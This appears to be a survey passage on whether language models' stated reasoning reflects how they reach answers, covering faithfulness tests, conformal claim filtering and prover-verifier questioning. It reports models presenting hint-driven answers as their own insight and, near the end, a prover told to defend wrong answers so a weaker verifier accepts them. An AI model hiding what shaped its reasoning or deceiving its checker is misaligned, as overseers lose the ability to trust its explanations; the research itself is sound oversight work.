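Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning helps produce its answer by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the model gives the same answer after researchers insert a serious mistake into its reasoning, it probably bypassed the reasoning.

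In 2023, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and paraphrased it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), they found that models varied widely in how much they relied on their reasoning, and that larger and more capable models seemed to rely on it less. The same paper describes later work that found models relied on their reasoning more when a problem needed more computation or when they had been trained specifically to reason. This fits the results with hints that models had to work out.

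*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in pairs of a model's responses to the same question. When the two answers were opposite, the reasoning was still about 96% as similar as when the answers matched. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. For the other models, most of the text would have fitted either answer.

A model's reasoning can leave out what shaped it, even if the answer depends on that reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues tracked OLMo 3 through its training. After the stage that used example answers, the model often derived the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it would follow the hint. After the next stage it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer and present this as its own insight. Deleting such an argument might well change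 the answer, but the argument doesn't reveal why the model was working toward that answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer by studying the network's internal numbers. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict the model's final answer while the model is still writing. Young cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues that used probes and found that models often settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. A probe alone can't prove that the later reasoning had no effect, because it might have been a check that could have changed the answer. To test that, researchers have to change the internal numbers, as in the earlier experiment that swapped Texas for California. Such experiments provide the most direct evidence of how a model reached an answer, but each covers only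 the patterns that researchers have identified and changed.

### Reasons given afterwards

Researchers can test a reason that a model gives after its answer by treating it as a prediction about the model. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to classify a text, such as a film review, and then to edit the text just enough to change their own classification. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and checked whether its classification changed. Among ten models from two older families, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

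Telling the models to name the key evidence first made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits matched the passages people considered important more closely, but they changed the classification less reliably.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. If their accuracy is *a*<sub>0</sub> without the explanation and *a*<sub>1</sub> with it, the gain is

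$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 30%, because they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack. Some explanations came before the answer and others after it, so the figures don't measure the effect of explanations given afterwards separately.

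This is the best evidence that stated reasons are worth reading. They give people information about the model's other answers, which many feature attributions can't be relied on to do. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

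A user can check a stated reason in the same way. If a model's explanation gives a patient's age as the reason for its diagnosis, the doctor can change the age, ask again and see whether the diagnosis changes. The doctor should ask both versions of the question several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same question.

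### Filtering an answer claim by claim

Conformal prediction can't list every possible answer, but it can shorten the answer that the model gave. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a method that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) and *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describe. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Collect *n* questions with reference answers, have the model answer them, and split each of its answers into separate claims.
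2. Give every claim a confidence score, and use the reference answers to mark it true or false.
3. Score each whole answer by the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or 0 if it has none.
4. Sort these scores and choose the threshold by the same rule as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new question, keep only the claims whose confidence is above the threshold.

In symbols, if *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the confidence of claim *j* in answer *i*,

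$$s_i = \max\{p_{ij} : \text{claim } j \text{ is false}\}, \qquad \Pr\big(\text{all claims kept for a new question are true}\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The claims kept are all true exactly when the new answer's score is no higher than the threshold, so the earlier ranking argument applies to whole answers. This guarantee is stronger than making each claim 90% likely to be true. If five independent claims were each 90% likely to be true, all five would be true only 59% of the time.

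Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, and the 90th smallest score is 0.75. A patient asks about aspirin, and the model's answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relieves pain | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| It lowers fever | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| It can cause stomach bleeding | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| Bayer began selling it in 1899 | 0.71 | yes | no |
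| It is safe for children with flu | 0.42 | no | no |

The filter removes the dangerous claim but also a true one. If the model's confidence in the claim about children with flu had been higher, at 0.80, the filter would have kept it, and the answer would have counted among the 10% of failures. The guarantee limits how often such failures happen, regardless of how harmful the false claim is.

An empty answer counts as a success, so the guarantee can hold even if the filter removes every claim and the patient learns nothing. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges filtered answers by how many claims survive, which depends on how well the confidence scores separate true from false claims. The guarantee also does not cover omissions. If the warning about stomach bleeding had scored 0.74, the filter would have removed it, and the patient would have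 read two true claims and got a misleading picture of the drug.

The new question must be exchangeable with the calibration questions. The 90% is again an average, so answers about rare drugs may contain false claims much more often than answers about common ones. *Conformal Policy Control* mentions an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for chosen groups of questions.

"True" also has a narrower meaning here than a patient might expect. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if a scoring function, which may itself be a trained model, rates its support from the reference text above a chosen cutoff. If the function rates false claims above the cutoff, the filter can meet its target and still show them to patients.

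The original method does not account for how claims in an argument depend on one another. Suppose a model says that an applicant has 18 points, that the bank requires 20, and that the bank therefore refused her a loan. If the filter drops the second claim, the conclusion no longer follows. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims depend on which to extend the guarantee, so that claims must be both correct and properly supported by the others. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this extension assumes access to the true dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

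### Questions from a second model

Another approach has a second model question the first before the system accepts or withholds the whole answer. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The other model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim. If challenged, the prover must defend the claim or change its answer. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed its answer.

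Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse these experiments further. The first three rows below are for 198 graduate-level science questions, and the last two for 513 harder ones from a collection called Humanity's Last Exam:

| Prover and verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
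|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 (harder) | 25% | 32% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro (harder) | 73% | 37% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

For the first pair, *Trust but Verify* reports that the verifier accepted more answers, with a lower accuracy of 84.2% among them. Both versions show a large gap in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest.

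Questioning separates right answers from wrong ones when the wrong ones are harder to defend. A verifier that can't solve a chemistry problem can still ask how the second step of the calculation follows from the first, and notice a wrong sign. But if the prover relies on a false claim, the verifier needs enough knowledge to doubt it. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge.

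In one comparison, the simpler method of checking whether repeated answers agree did at least as well as questioning by a verifier. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each science question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. A verifier that had to ask at least one question before accepting an answer accepted 65% of the answers, and 89.9% of those were right. Questioning took about six model calls instead of eight. The two methods catch different mistakes, so accuracy was higher, at 96.3%, on the 54% of questions where all eight answers agreed and the verifier accepted the answer.

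None of these figures is a guarantee of soundness like the one for self-proving models, whose verifier people have analysed. Zhang and colleagues show how a person questioning a language model could have such a guarantee too. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a complete list of *J* requirements that it must meet. She picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule violates at least one requirement, the chance that it survives *n* such checks is at most

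$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{J}\Big)^n$$

With 100 requirements, she needs 299 checks to bring this below 5%, and more if she sometimes makes mistakes. The limit holds however persuasive the model is, because she chooses what to check at random and judges it against the records.

When Haiku questions Sonnet about chemistry, it has no complete list of possible errors, and nobody knows the chance that its next question will expose a particular one. To measure how easily Haiku accepts wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are averages for two ways of deceiving one verifier, and a prover trained to find arguments that Haiku accepts might succeed far more often.
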